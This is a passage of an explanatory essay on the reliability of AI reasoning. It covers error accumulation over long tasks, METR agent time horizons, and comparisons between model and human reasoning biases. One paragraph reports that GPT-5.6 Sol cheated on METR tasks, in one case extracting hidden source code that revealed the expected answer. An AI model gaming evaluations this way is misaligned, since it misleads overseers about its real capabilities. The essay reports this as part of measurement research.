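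Papazov and colleagues then extracted a short table of rules from the trained networks and proved that the rules match the schoolbook method for numbers of any length. They did the same for multiplication and for a program that can run any other program written in a simple code. The proofs apply to the extracted rules, but proving that the original networks are also exact requires further assumptions, which the tests support.

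Papazov and colleagues used an ordinary average over examples as their training objective, so minimizing an average does not rule out exactness. Their result depended on including the worked steps in training. They cite a 1967 theorem by E. Mark Gold, which shows that no algorithm can identify every computable function from questions and final answers alone. Training on the steps avoids that limit. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) proves a related guarantee for algorithms on networks of connected points, although the proof assumes an infinitely wide neural network.

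This supports György and colleagues, who believe that exact learning is possible and want researchers to aim for it. But it counts against using their theorems to argue that systems trained on examples must always make errors. So far, the proofs cover only small networks with a single narrow task, and no comparable proof exists for a general language model.

Another reply is that developers keep repairing the failures that critics report. György and colleagues accept that these repairs may eventually produce an exact model, or at least one that is coherent for all practical purposes. They were not convinced in 2025, because people kept finding new failures of the same kind. They also argue that as societies give AI systems more power, even an unlikely mistake may be unacceptable if it could lead to a catastrophe. That is a reason to want an exact model, but it doesn't show that repairs can't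 produce one.

### Do high scores on hard problems settle the matter?

Some of the strongest evidence of reliable reasoning comes from physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research calculations with answers that are easy to check but hard to guess. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. With web search and the ability to write programs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 final answers right, at an average cost of about $2.30. Without web search it got 46 right, and it wrongly dismissed two of the four it missed as impossible.

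The one problem that Astra missed in both conditions asked for an equation that would produce a given curve. The intended solution involved some play on the terms of the question, and no other model found it either. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but when they consulted the physicists who had supplied the problems, they found that the mistakes were in the human solutions.

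György and colleagues' view that leading systems "regularly and consistently falter" on easy deductions is hard to reconcile with this result. A system that faltered that often could hardly complete 49 research calculations, each of which depends on many correct steps. Their description fitted many models in 2025 but no longer fits the best ones.

A high score on a sample of problems cannot establish that a system is correct on every input. The comparison program that is wrong about every tie would get a perfect score on 50 random pairs about 95% of the time. If Astra's 50 problems were a random sample of such calculations, one failure would be compatible with a true error rate anywhere from almost zero to about 11%. Showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 correct answers in a row, and even then, the system could always fail on some rare type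 of question. Chandra and colleagues ran each system only once, and they chose problems that represent research rather than ones designed to cause errors. They expect that someone looking for more problems like the one Astra missed could find them.

In 2026, AI systems also produced computer-checked proofs that settled major open problems. Chandra and colleagues mention the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem about fluid flow and the "dying percolation conjecture" about random networks. Each proof is a long deduction with no false steps, which shows that a system trained on statistical associations can reason soundly about difficult matters. But a proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so a finished proof doesn't show how many faulty ones the system produced along the way.

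Showing that a program is right in every case takes a different kind of evidence. For two numbers of ten binary digits, a computer can try all 1,048,576 pairs in moments. With 32 digits each, there are 1.8 × 10^19 pairs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take almost 600 years. Beyond that size, the practical alternative is a proof about the program itself, like those Papazov and colleagues gave for their extracted rules.

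## Do small errors at each step make long tasks fail?

A system that almost always gets a single step right can still fail at a long task, because every extra step is another chance to go wrong. In 2023 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argued on this ground that language models that write one token after another are "doomed". Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) restate the argument in *Beyond Exponential Decay* before criticising it. If each token is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, then all n tokens of an answer are right with probability

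P = (1 − e)^n

With an error rate of 1% per token, an answer of 100 tokens is right 37% of the time, and an answer of 1,000 tokens is right 0.004% of the time. At any fixed error rate above zero, the chance that the whole answer is right approaches zero as the answer gets longer.

By the same formula, small improvements in accuracy are valuable. With a 1% error rate, the chance of success falls to one half after 69 steps, and with a 0.1% error rate, after 693. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% accuracy looks marginal on a test of single steps, but it makes the achievable task ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that tests with short tasks can hide rapid progress. The error rate can also be zero. The small networks that Papazov and colleagues trained could add numbers of up to 5,000 digits, which would be almost impossible with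 even a 0.1% risk of error at each digit.

LeCun's conclusion needs three more premises: every step carries the same risk of error, an error at one step does not affect the risk at the next, and no error can be repaired.

### Are all tokens equally risky?

A model that writes "large" instead of "big" has rarely spoiled its answer, whereas one wrong date may ruin it. Arbuzov and colleagues separate out the "key tokens", such as factual claims and logical connectives, whose correctness depends on distant parts of the text or on general knowledge. Grammar and the neighbouring words largely settle the rest. If k of the n tokens are key tokens, the formula becomes

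P ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

where e_key and e_non are the two error rates. Their main evidence is an earlier measurement in which about 9% of the tokens in natural text depended noticeably on distant context. With 90 key tokens in a text of 1,000, a 1% risk at each and no risk elsewhere, the chance of success is 40% instead of 0.004%.

Most of that gain comes from assuming fewer errors in total. If the average risk stays at 1% per token but falls entirely on the key tokens, a text of 100 tokens has nine key tokens with a risk of 11% each. The chance of success is then 35%, slightly lower than if the risk were spread evenly. Unequal risk alone therefore doesn't make long answers more likely to succeed. Their chances improve if most errors are harmless, or if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text.

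Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that the number of key tokens, k, grows more slowly than the length of the text, n, because even a book-length argument may depend on a limited number of decisions. If k stopped growing at some point, further length would not lower the chance of success. If k grew with the square root of n, a text of 10,000 tokens would have 100 key tokens and, with a 1% chance of error at each, a 37% chance of success. But their measurement is evidence against slower growth. If 9% of tokens are key tokens at every length, k grows in proportion to n, and the chance of success still decays exponentially, though about 11 times more slowly than if every token were key.

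Nobody has fitted the two-rate formula to data. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that no study has measured k and both error rates on a single benchmark. The 9% figure measures how much tokens depend on distant text, not how often models get them wrong.

### What happens after the first mistake?

A person who notices a wrong figure halfway through a calculation can go back and correct it. Even a modest ability to do this changes the long-run result. Suppose that at each step a model has a 1% chance of going off track and, once off track, a 10% chance of getting back on. The share of runs on track settles at 0.10/(0.01 + 0.10), or about 91%, however long the task is. If repair is as unlikely as error, the share settles at 50%. It falls to zero only if repair is impossible.

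Arbuzov and colleagues say that current models routinely correct themselves, revising earlier interpretations in later text. They also cite a study in which researchers recovered the right answer from models' internal layers in more than 80% of the cases where the final output was wrong. So the information needed to correct an error is often present, although the study doesn't show how often models use it. Some errors also can't be undone by better reasoning afterwards, such as an agent sending an email to the wrong person.

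Sinha and colleagues measured an effect in the opposite direction, which contradicts the premise that errors are independent. They gave models the plan and knowledge needed for a long task, so that the models only had to carry it out. Models were more likely to make mistakes when the context already contained their earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, but "thinking", in which a model works through the task before it answers, reduced it.

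A higher risk of error after a mistake changes LeCun's formula less than one might expect, because the chance of a perfect run depends only on the risk before the first error. Suppose the risk is 1% per step in a clean context and 5% after any mistake. A run of 100 steps still has a 37% chance of being perfect, but the average number of errors is about 2.5, rather than the 1 expected if the risk had stayed at 1%. The effect is most harmful in tasks that tolerate a few errors, or where the model would otherwise have recovered.

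An obvious precaution is to check each intermediate result before building on it. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse a system that keeps the first result to pass a check, retries after a rejection, and gives up on the task after R rejections in a row. Let ρ be the chance that the check rejects an attempt, and α the share of accepted results that are wrong. They prove that a task of N steps succeeds with a probability of at least

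[(1 − ρ^R)(1 − α)]^N

Allowing more retries reduces ρ^R, the risk of running out of attempts, but doesn't change α, because every attempt comes from the same model and goes through the same check. If 1% of accepted results are wrong, the guaranteed chance of getting 100 steps right is at most 37%, even with unlimited retries. This is LeCun's formula applied only to the errors that the check misses.

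Guaranteeing 95% success over 100 steps requires that fewer than about one in 1,950 accepted results be wrong. In an example from Liu and colleagues, one accepted result in 5,000 is wrong and the check rejects half of all attempts. Allowing up to twelve attempts per step then guarantees a success rate above 95.6%, and the whole task takes fewer than 200 attempts on average. These guarantees assume the worst case, in which any wrong result the system accepts makes the task fail. A system that can repair such results later may do better.

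The theorem is also a mathematical model, and the experiments in the same paper do not test it. In one experiment, four DeepSeek models attempted two unrelated maths problems. They solved the second 57.2% of the time when the prompt included their answer to the first, and 58.3% of the time when it also included their unchecked reasoning. Mistakes in that reasoning evidently did little harm overall, but because the problems were unrelated, a wrong answer to the first need not affect the second. The instructions in the two prompts also differed.

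### How far does one error spread?

Majumdar, who proposed the reliability ceiling, also analyses how an error early in a text affects what follows. An output counts as acceptable while its distance from the correct one, the "drift", stays within some tolerance. A synonym causes no drift if only the meaning matters. Suppose that each token has a probability of at least ε of exceeding the whole tolerance by itself. The probability of an acceptable text of L tokens is then at most

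γ(L) · e^(−εL)

The second factor is almost the same as (1 − ε)^L. The first, γ(L), is between 0 and 1 and represents the extra loss due to earlier errors. A text that has already drifted has less tolerance left, so a smaller mistake can spoil it. The proof assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error, so it can't be evidence that errors are beyond repair.

How quickly γ(L) shrinks depends on which parts of the text depend on one another. In much computer code, a token depends mainly on others nearby, such as a matching bracket. In a poem, the rhyme scheme and tone can connect every line with every other. Majumdar proves that γ(L) shrinks exponentially with length when dependencies are dense, as in the poem, and that it stays above some exponentially shrinking bound when they reach only a fixed distance. He concludes that code withstands errors better than poetry does. That is plausible,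 but the bounds alone don't establish it. He also notes that γ(L) can never shrink faster than exponentially, so a bound of the second kind holds for any text. A comparison would need the actual rates, which the proof doesn't determine.

Intermittent checks can interrupt the accumulation of errors. If a perfect verifier finds a deviation and replaces the text so far with a correct version, the drift returns to zero, so an early error raises the risk only until the next check. The verifier doesn't reduce ε, the risk that a single token is fatal on its own. A verifier is easier to build for code, where a program can check syntax as the text grows, than for a poem whose quality depends on lines not yet written.

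Checking for errors during a task can save many steps if the system can redo only the faulty part. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each with a 1% risk of error. With a perfect check only at the end, the system has to start over after each failed attempt, and it needs 2.7 attempts on average, or about 273 steps. With a perfect check after every ten steps, it repeats only the block that failed and finishes after about 111 steps on average.

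### The half-life of an AI agent

The argument can be tested by giving AI agents whole tasks. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, gives agents tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long a skilled person would need for each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it then fits a curve relating each agent's success rate to this human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent runs, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

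The philosopher Toby Ord noticed that a very simple rule fitted METR's early results. Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that an agent has a constant risk of failing during each minute of human time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon h is its half-life:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing an eight-hour task has only a 25% chance of completing a 16-hour task, because it must succeed in both halves. The rule also predicts that an agent's 80% horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, is about a third of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original data, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord took the rule's fit to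 the data as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes.

He also noticed that people did not follow the rule. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant risk of failure would give them about 6% at 12 hours, but their success rate at that length was above 20%.

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis. Gus Hamilton had reanalysed METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which allows the risk to change as the task goes on:

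S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The risk of failure is constant if k is 1 and falls over the course of a task if k is below 1. Hamilton estimated that k was below 1 for every model. It was near 0.6 for most agents and about 0.37 for people. Newer models had a lower risk at every point in a task, but k hardly changed.

The table compares three curves with the same 50% horizon of one hour:

| Human time for the task | Constant risk (k = 1) | Typical agent (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
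|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |

Under the revision, predicted success is therefore higher on long tasks and lower on short ones. Whether a lower k is better depends on which tasks someone needs done.

### Do agents become safer as they go on?

A falling risk might mean that agents recover from mistakes or settle into a task, but it can also arise simply because some tasks are easier than others. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 15 minutes on half of the tasks and four hours on the other half. It succeeds on 45% of one-hour tasks. If the overall risk were constant, it would succeed on 4% of four-hour tasks, but it actually succeeds on 25%, because nearly all its successes at that length are on the easier kind of task. The overall risk falls with length even though the risk within each task is constant. Ord pointed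 out this possibility in 2025, along with a similar one for people of different abilities.

METR's data suggest that an agent's success depends heavily on the particular task. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR usually runs each task six times. If each run were an independent coin toss, the agent would succeed all six times on only one task in 64 and fail all six times on another one in 64. Random slips at each step can't explain this pattern by themselves. Something about the task usually decided the result, so running the agent again would help only on the third of tasks with mixed results.

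Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, although it would have risen a lot if each extra minute added the same risk. Extending a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

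The 99% horizon, which matters for much practical work, is especially uncertain. For an agent with a one-hour 50% horizon, a constant risk implies a 99% horizon of 52 seconds, while k = 0.6 implies three seconds. The value for people, k = 0.37, implies 0.04 seconds, which is too short for any task, so the curve can't be reliable that far from the data. METR's type of curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord reports that it gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data, but concludes that the data aren't enough to decide between them. METR publishes no 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

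### METR's recent time horizons

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports METR's horizons for GPT-5 as two hours and 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Given the 50% horizon, a constant risk of failure would predict an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. The revised curve, with k = 0.6, would predict 21 minutes, which is closer to METR's figure.

Horizons have grown quickly since then, but the estimates have become less precise. Cotra (2026) of METR writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, compared with about five for Opus 4.5. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the best models had solved most of the tasks and few very long ones remained. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

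Cheating also makes the horizon hard to measure. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated attempts to exploit the test. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software.

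The human times are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that a systematic error in them as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more certain than any single horizon estimate.

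METR responded in November 2026 by adding much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving at tasks whose results a program can check, but they remained weaker at work that requires judgment. When models had to design new tests for AI systems, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

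Success also seems to drop at much shorter task lengths in everyday work inside AI companies. Figures in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Matching models would have horizons 33 and 41 times as long on METR's scale. Naam estimated the METR horizons from a general index of capability, not from METR's tests, and he lists as one objection to his comparison that some tasks may be impossible. But if the gap is even roughly right, the number of steps can't be the main reason for it, since both horizons measure task length by the time a human would need. An agent that fails a fifth of 12-minute jobs at work, yet manages hours of well-specified programming, is more likely to be missing context or a clear goal than to be accumulating small errors.

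## How do the reasoning errors of people compare?

People also misread questions, lose track of long tasks and jump to conclusions, even though they aren't trained to predict the next word. Psychologists have studied such errors for decades using puzzles with a definite right answer, and researchers now give language models the same puzzles. If people fail in the same ways, either statistical association is not the cause or people rely on it too. The comparison also affects how much error anyone should accept from a machine that does a person's job.

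### Wason's four cards

Peter Wason's selection task, from 1966, is one of the most studied puzzles in psychology. *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* describes the traditional version, in which four cards show A, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and someone claims that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The task is to name the cards one has to turn over to check the claim.

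The answer is A and 7. An odd number behind the A would refute the claim, and so would a vowel behind the 7. The 4 is irrelevant, because the claim allows consonants to have even numbers too. Of the first 128 students who tried the puzzle, only five solved it. The most common choice was A and 4 (46%), followed by A alone (33%).

A familiar rule makes the puzzle easier. Suppose that people who drink alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16". Far more people see that they have to check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink, although the logic is the same. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta et al., 2024) reviews this research and notes that even academic mathematicians solved the abstract version less than half the time.

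### Believable conclusions

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion, and it is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983) tested whether people can judge validity without being swayed by what they already believe.

One of their valid arguments was roughly that no cigarettes are cheap and some addictive things are cheap, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. Swapping "cigarettes" and "addictive things" in the premises but not in the conclusion makes the argument invalid, because the new premises allow every addictive thing to be an expensive cigarette. The conclusion is still true in the real world, so people may be tempted to accept the argument. Other versions had conclusions that people tend to disbelieve, such as "some cigarettes are not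 addictive".

The table gives the percentage of answers that accepted the conclusion as following from the premises:

| Argument | Experiment 1 (24 people) | Experiment 2 (64 people) | Experiment 3 (32 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 8% | 13% | 6% |

When logic and belief agreed, participants were right about 90% of the time. When the two conflicted, they were right 27%, 48% and 43% of the time in the three experiments, all below the 50% expected from random guessing.

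Evans and colleagues tested whether the bias came from the design of their experiments. Most participants read the premises inside a short news-style passage, but a group that saw only the premises was just as biased, as was a group that did not have to explain its answers. In the third experiment, the researchers stressed that participants should accept a conclusion only if it followed from the information given, and the bias remained.

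The effect is easy to reproduce with a single argument. In a 2019 experiment described in *How to Get Rid of the Belief Bias*, participants judged whether "all roses are flowers" follows from the premises that all flowers fade and all roses fade. It does not, because curtains also fade, and the same reasoning would prove that all curtains are flowers. Only 4% of 50 untrained participants and 10% of 80 trained ones rejected the argument.

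How belief affects reasoning is less clear. Evans and colleagues suggested that people might accept a conclusion they agree with and check the logic only when they disagree. That would make them better at spotting invalid arguments when the conclusion is unbelievable. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) combined 22 studies with 993 participants and found that a believable conclusion made people more likely to call any argument valid, but did not generally change how well they told valid arguments from invalid ones. The pattern varied with people's reasoning ability.

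### An associative system and a rule-based one

The psychologist Steven Sloman used errors like these to argue, in *The empirical case for two systems of reasoning* (1996), that people have two systems of reasoning. He described one as associative, because it works by similarity and by what tends to occur together in time. The other follows rules and works with symbols and variables. The two can produce different answers to the same problem at the same time.

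Sloman's evidence includes a puzzle by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares deeply about discrimination. People are asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Between 80% and 90% choose the second option, which cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Many people who accept this proof still feel that their first answer was right. Sloman took this contradiction as a sign that two systems had produced different answers.

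In *How Do We Tell an Association From a Rule?*, Gigerenzer and Regier (1996) replied that the division combines several distinctions that do not coincide. A Bayesian network, for example, is a program that sounds associative because it weighs many uncertain pieces of evidence against one another, but it explicitly follows the rules of probability.

They also argued that people can hold contradictory beliefs for other reasons. Between 30% and 40% of participants seem to take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and *not* a feminist, and on that reading the popular answer is sensible. In Wason's task, a choice that logic rules out can be right under a different formal theory, such as one about which card is likely to be most informative. A person torn between two answers may therefore be undecided about which set of rules to apply. *Contra Kahneman, your mind’s fast and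 intuitive “System One” is capable of logic* (Jarrett, 2016) reports later evidence that quick intuition can be logical, which also complicates the division.

Lampinen and colleagues found that one network could show both kinds of behaviour that Sloman attributes to two systems in people. When a strong language model answered Wason's task directly, its performance depended heavily on whether the rule was familiar, but after a prompt that demonstrated step-by-step reasoning, it did fairly well with arbitrary and nonsense rules too. People may still have two systems, but these kinds of behaviour do not require them. This is a reason to doubt a criticism that could be based on Sloman's account, that language models have only the associative system.

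### Do errors reveal a lack of ability?

Futility Closet's *Logic and Belief* (2015) quotes Evans and colleagues as writing that their findings raise questions about people's "rational competence". In this debate, competence is a person's underlying grasp of the rules, and performance is what the person does on a given occasion. For example, someone who knows how to do long multiplication may forget to carry a digit when tired, which is a failure of performance and not evidence that they lack competence.

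The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1981 that no experiment could show that ordinary people lack the competence to reason. He said that our standards of good reasoning come from the considered intuitions of ordinary people, so those people must be able to meet them. He concluded that their failures in the laboratory must have other causes, such as distraction, missing education or an experimenter who has applied the wrong standard.

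Keith Stanovich and Richard West replied in 2000 that if passing distractions caused the errors, the errors should be random, and a person's failure on one puzzle would barely help predict how they did on the next. In their studies, people who did well on one reasoning task tended to do well on others, and on tests of general ability. They concluded that momentary lapses could not explain most of the errors. Some might instead come from limited mental capacity, a different reading of the question, or a disputed standard for the right answer.

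People are not fully consistent, though. In the third experiment of Evans and colleagues, each participant judged two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Among both those who accepted one argument and those who rejected it, about half accepted the other. In that small sample, participants seemed to resolve the same conflict between logic and belief differently from one argument to the next.

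Cohen's argument does not apply to language models, because nobody derives the standards of logic from a model's intuitions. The distinction is still useful, because we can ask whether a model with the same parameters gives the right answer under better conditions. For example, when Malek and colleagues disguised trivial puzzles, models that had failed the familiar wording solved some of the same problems in a new setting, so they did not lack the ability. More time or another attempt may help with this kind of failure, but a program that has learned "larger" instead of "at least as large" will get every tie wrong regardless.

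The psychologist James Reason drew a related distinction in *Human Error* (1990). In a slip, a person has the right plan but carries it out wrongly, like a cook who reaches for the salt instead of the sugar. In a lapse, the person forgets a step. In a mistake, the person carries out the plan correctly, but the plan is wrong, as when a doctor treats a patient for an illness the patient doesn't have. People often notice their slips because the result differs from what they intended, but mistakes are harder to notice because nothing seems to have gone wrong.

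Reason's categories of error depend on what someone intended, and a wrong output rarely reveals an intention. So a model that drops a carry in long multiplication may not have made a slip, though it seems to have, and the same is true of an agent that forgets an early instruction and seems to have had a lapse. When GPT-5.2 gave 10,314 for 127 × 82, it may have got one step of a sound method wrong, or it may never have learned a method that handles that step.

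### The same logic problems for models

Lampinen and colleagues wrote new versions of three logic tasks, so that models could not have memorized the answers, and gave them to people and to language models such as PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. Both were more accurate on syllogisms when the logically correct answer matched common beliefs. In Wason's task, which required picking exactly two cards, people as a whole did no better than chance. Only the slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance, and only when the rules were realistic. The larger models generally did better than people.

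People and models also made different errors in Wason's task. People mostly chose the two cards named in the rule, as Wason's students had. The models did this less often and more often chose a card not named in the rule, like the K in the original puzzle. Lampinen and colleagues warn that this difference partly depends on how they scored the models' answers. The models they tested are now several generations old, so the study is mainly evidence of how earlier models resembled people.

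More recent work looks for the cause. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten models on arguments drawn from a set of 1,280 syllogisms. The next table converts their results for two models into the percentage of arguments judged valid, alongside the largest of the 1983 experiments:

| Argument | People (1983, experiment 2) | Qwen2.5-32B, direct answer | Qwen2.5-32B, step by step | Qwen3-14B, direct answer | Qwen3-14B, step by step |
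|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | 86% | 100% | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| Valid, implausible | 62% | 61% | 93% | 61% | 93% |
| Invalid, plausible | 66% | 33% | 13% | 9% | 1% |
| Invalid, implausible | 13% | 2% | 0% | 3% | 0% |

The people judged only a couple of argument forms and the models judged all 64 combinations of premises, so small differences between the columns mean little. Two differences are larger. First, when the models answered directly, they were biased in the same direction as people, but people erred most by accepting invalid arguments with believable conclusions, whereas both models erred most by rejecting valid arguments with implausible conclusions. Qwen3 rarely accepted invalid arguments with believable ones. Second, writing out the reasoning removed most of the models' bias without any change to their parameters.

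Bertolazzi and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity. For each model, they averaged the activity that preceded the answer "valid" and subtracted the average that preceded "invalid". The difference is a direction in the model's internal space, and adding it to the activity pushes the model towards "valid". They found a direction for "true" and "false" statements in the same way. The two directions were much alike, with a cosine similarity of roughly 0.5 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. Adding the direction for truth could change a model's answer about validity.

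Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that models learn from their training text to judge an argument's validity by the plausibility of its conclusion. Most valid arguments that people write down also have true premises, so the text contains few valid arguments with false conclusions. If so, plausibility is a statistical shortcut that gives the right answer for most arguments in ordinary text but the wrong one in a logic test. Bertolazzi and colleagues have not tested this explanation. Lampinen and colleagues proposed two possible origins, which are compatible with each other. Models may copy the faulty arguments that people write, or models and people may both have learned from experience that believable conclusions are usually right.

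The resemblance between models and people is also limited in other kinds of reasoning. In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) tested language models on arguments about what someone must or may do, and on arguments of the same form about what is certain or possible. Cognitive scientists commonly assume that people find the first kind easier. The models shared people's tendency to favour believable content, but neither kind was consistently easier for them. They had more trouble with negation than with the difference between valid and invalid arguments.

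### Have newer models lost the classic biases?

In *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) found that the latest models no longer made the classic errors when given the classic tests. But those tests appear in many books and web pages, so a model may simply recognize them. To find out, they tested eight models, each with and without step-by-step reasoning, on 50 textbook probability exercises and 20 problems on which intuition tends to mislead. Average accuracy was 96% on the exercises and 59% on the counterintuitive problems, where the best result was 84%, from ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning.

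Nearly all the models tested solved famous paradoxes almost perfectly, except Simpson's paradox, but average performance fell by more than 20% on disguised versions.

One of the disguised problems changes the answer as well as the story. In the original Monty Hall problem, one of three doors hides a car and the other two hide goats. The contestant picks a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another to reveal a goat. The contestant should then switch to the remaining door. In the new version, sheep replace the goats, and the contestant wants one particular sheep, which a billionaire will pay to get back. The host does not know that this sheep is special. He opens another door that hides a sheep, choosing at random if both of the others do, and reveals the ordinary sheep.

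The contestant should now keep the first door. If it hides the special sheep, the host is certain to reveal the ordinary one. If it hides the car, he does so only half the time. If it hides the ordinary sheep, he can't reveal it at all. The first door therefore has a two-in-three chance of hiding the special sheep. Several models nevertheless gave the well-known answer, which is to switch.

Familiarity clearly explains part of the improvement on classic tests, but not all of it, because a model that only recognized old puzzles would not reach 84% on problems the researchers had written or reworded to prevent recognition. Some of the stronger models recognized the source of a disguised problem anyway, so the measured drop may understate the role of memory. Avena and colleagues chose their 20 problems because the problems mislead people, and no people took the test, so a score of 59% may be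 well above what most people would achieve. The study also doesn't cover the strongest models of late 2026.

The models were also easy to mislead. When the prompt included a wrong answer as the user's opinion, average performance fell by 11% relative to the original score. When it included another model's wrong answer and reasoning, performance fell by 34%, and step-by-step reasoning did not clearly help. Bad advice misleads experts too. In an experiment on reading chest X-rays, physicians who received inaccurate advice performed roughly 40% worse than those who received accurate advice, whether the advice was labeled as coming from an AI or a colleague.

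*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) describes that experiment in its review of the evidence. The paper's own study appears below.

### Similar effects, different errors

Logic and probability are only a small part of what psychologists test. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, gave 54 open-weight models text versions of 13 psychological tasks and compared each result with data from people who had done the original task. The models often showed an effect in the same direction as people while making quite different errors:

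| Task | People | Models (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating nine digits in order | 33% correct | 75% correct |
| Repeating three digits backwards | 96% correct | 61% correct |
| Naming a colour when the written word matches it | 98% correct | 93% correct |
| Naming a colour when the written word conflicts with it | 93% correct | 56% correct |
| Wrongly reporting that an ordinary letter matches the one two places earlier | 7% | 33% |

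A person who could repeat nine digits would have no trouble reversing three, so human experience is a poor guide to which tasks will be hard for these models. The digits and letters stayed visible to the models, so none of these figures measures memory in the human sense. The models may also have misunderstood some instructions.

Hou and colleagues found that a model's scores on the 13 tasks tended to rise and fall together, and that the shared part was closely tied to the model's size. Stanovich and West found a similar link between tasks in people, and both results suggest that random slips do not explain most of the differences. But larger models did not consistently perform more like people. In a task that requires withholding a response to certain signals, people responded wrongly 21% of the time, while none of the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters did. Most of these nine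 models still reported far too many matching letters.

The models' stated confidence was also a worse indicator of whether an answer was right. On a set of general knowledge questions, the models answered 66% correctly with an average confidence of 86%, while people answered 72% correctly with an average confidence of 79%. If we pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random and count ties as half, the right one has the higher confidence 71% of the time for people and 57% for models, compared with 50% by chance.

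The models often had the information needed for better judgments. When Hou and colleagues used the probabilities the models gave to the two possible answers, instead of the models' stated confidence, the models did about as well as people. The gap in stated confidence was also small and uncertain in the nine largest models. The study included no closed models, so the results do not show how far the best systems from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google share these weaknesses.

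### Missing what nobody asked about

In a well-known experiment, about half of the people counting basketball passes in a video failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit walking through the game. Experts also miss unexpected things in their own field. When researchers placed a small picture of a gorilla in a chest scan, 83% of the radiologists searching it for lung nodules did not report it. In another study, 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron poisoning in the eye when asked whether the patient had a melanoma.

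Shin tested whether a narrow request has a similar effect on models. He wrote 64 short radiology cases, each with a lung nodule and a second, life-threatening finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. Each model received every case with three instructions: to report all significant findings, to give a detailed work-up of the nodule, or to report only the nodule. Two of the tested models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, also judged whether each response mentioned the life-threatening finding.

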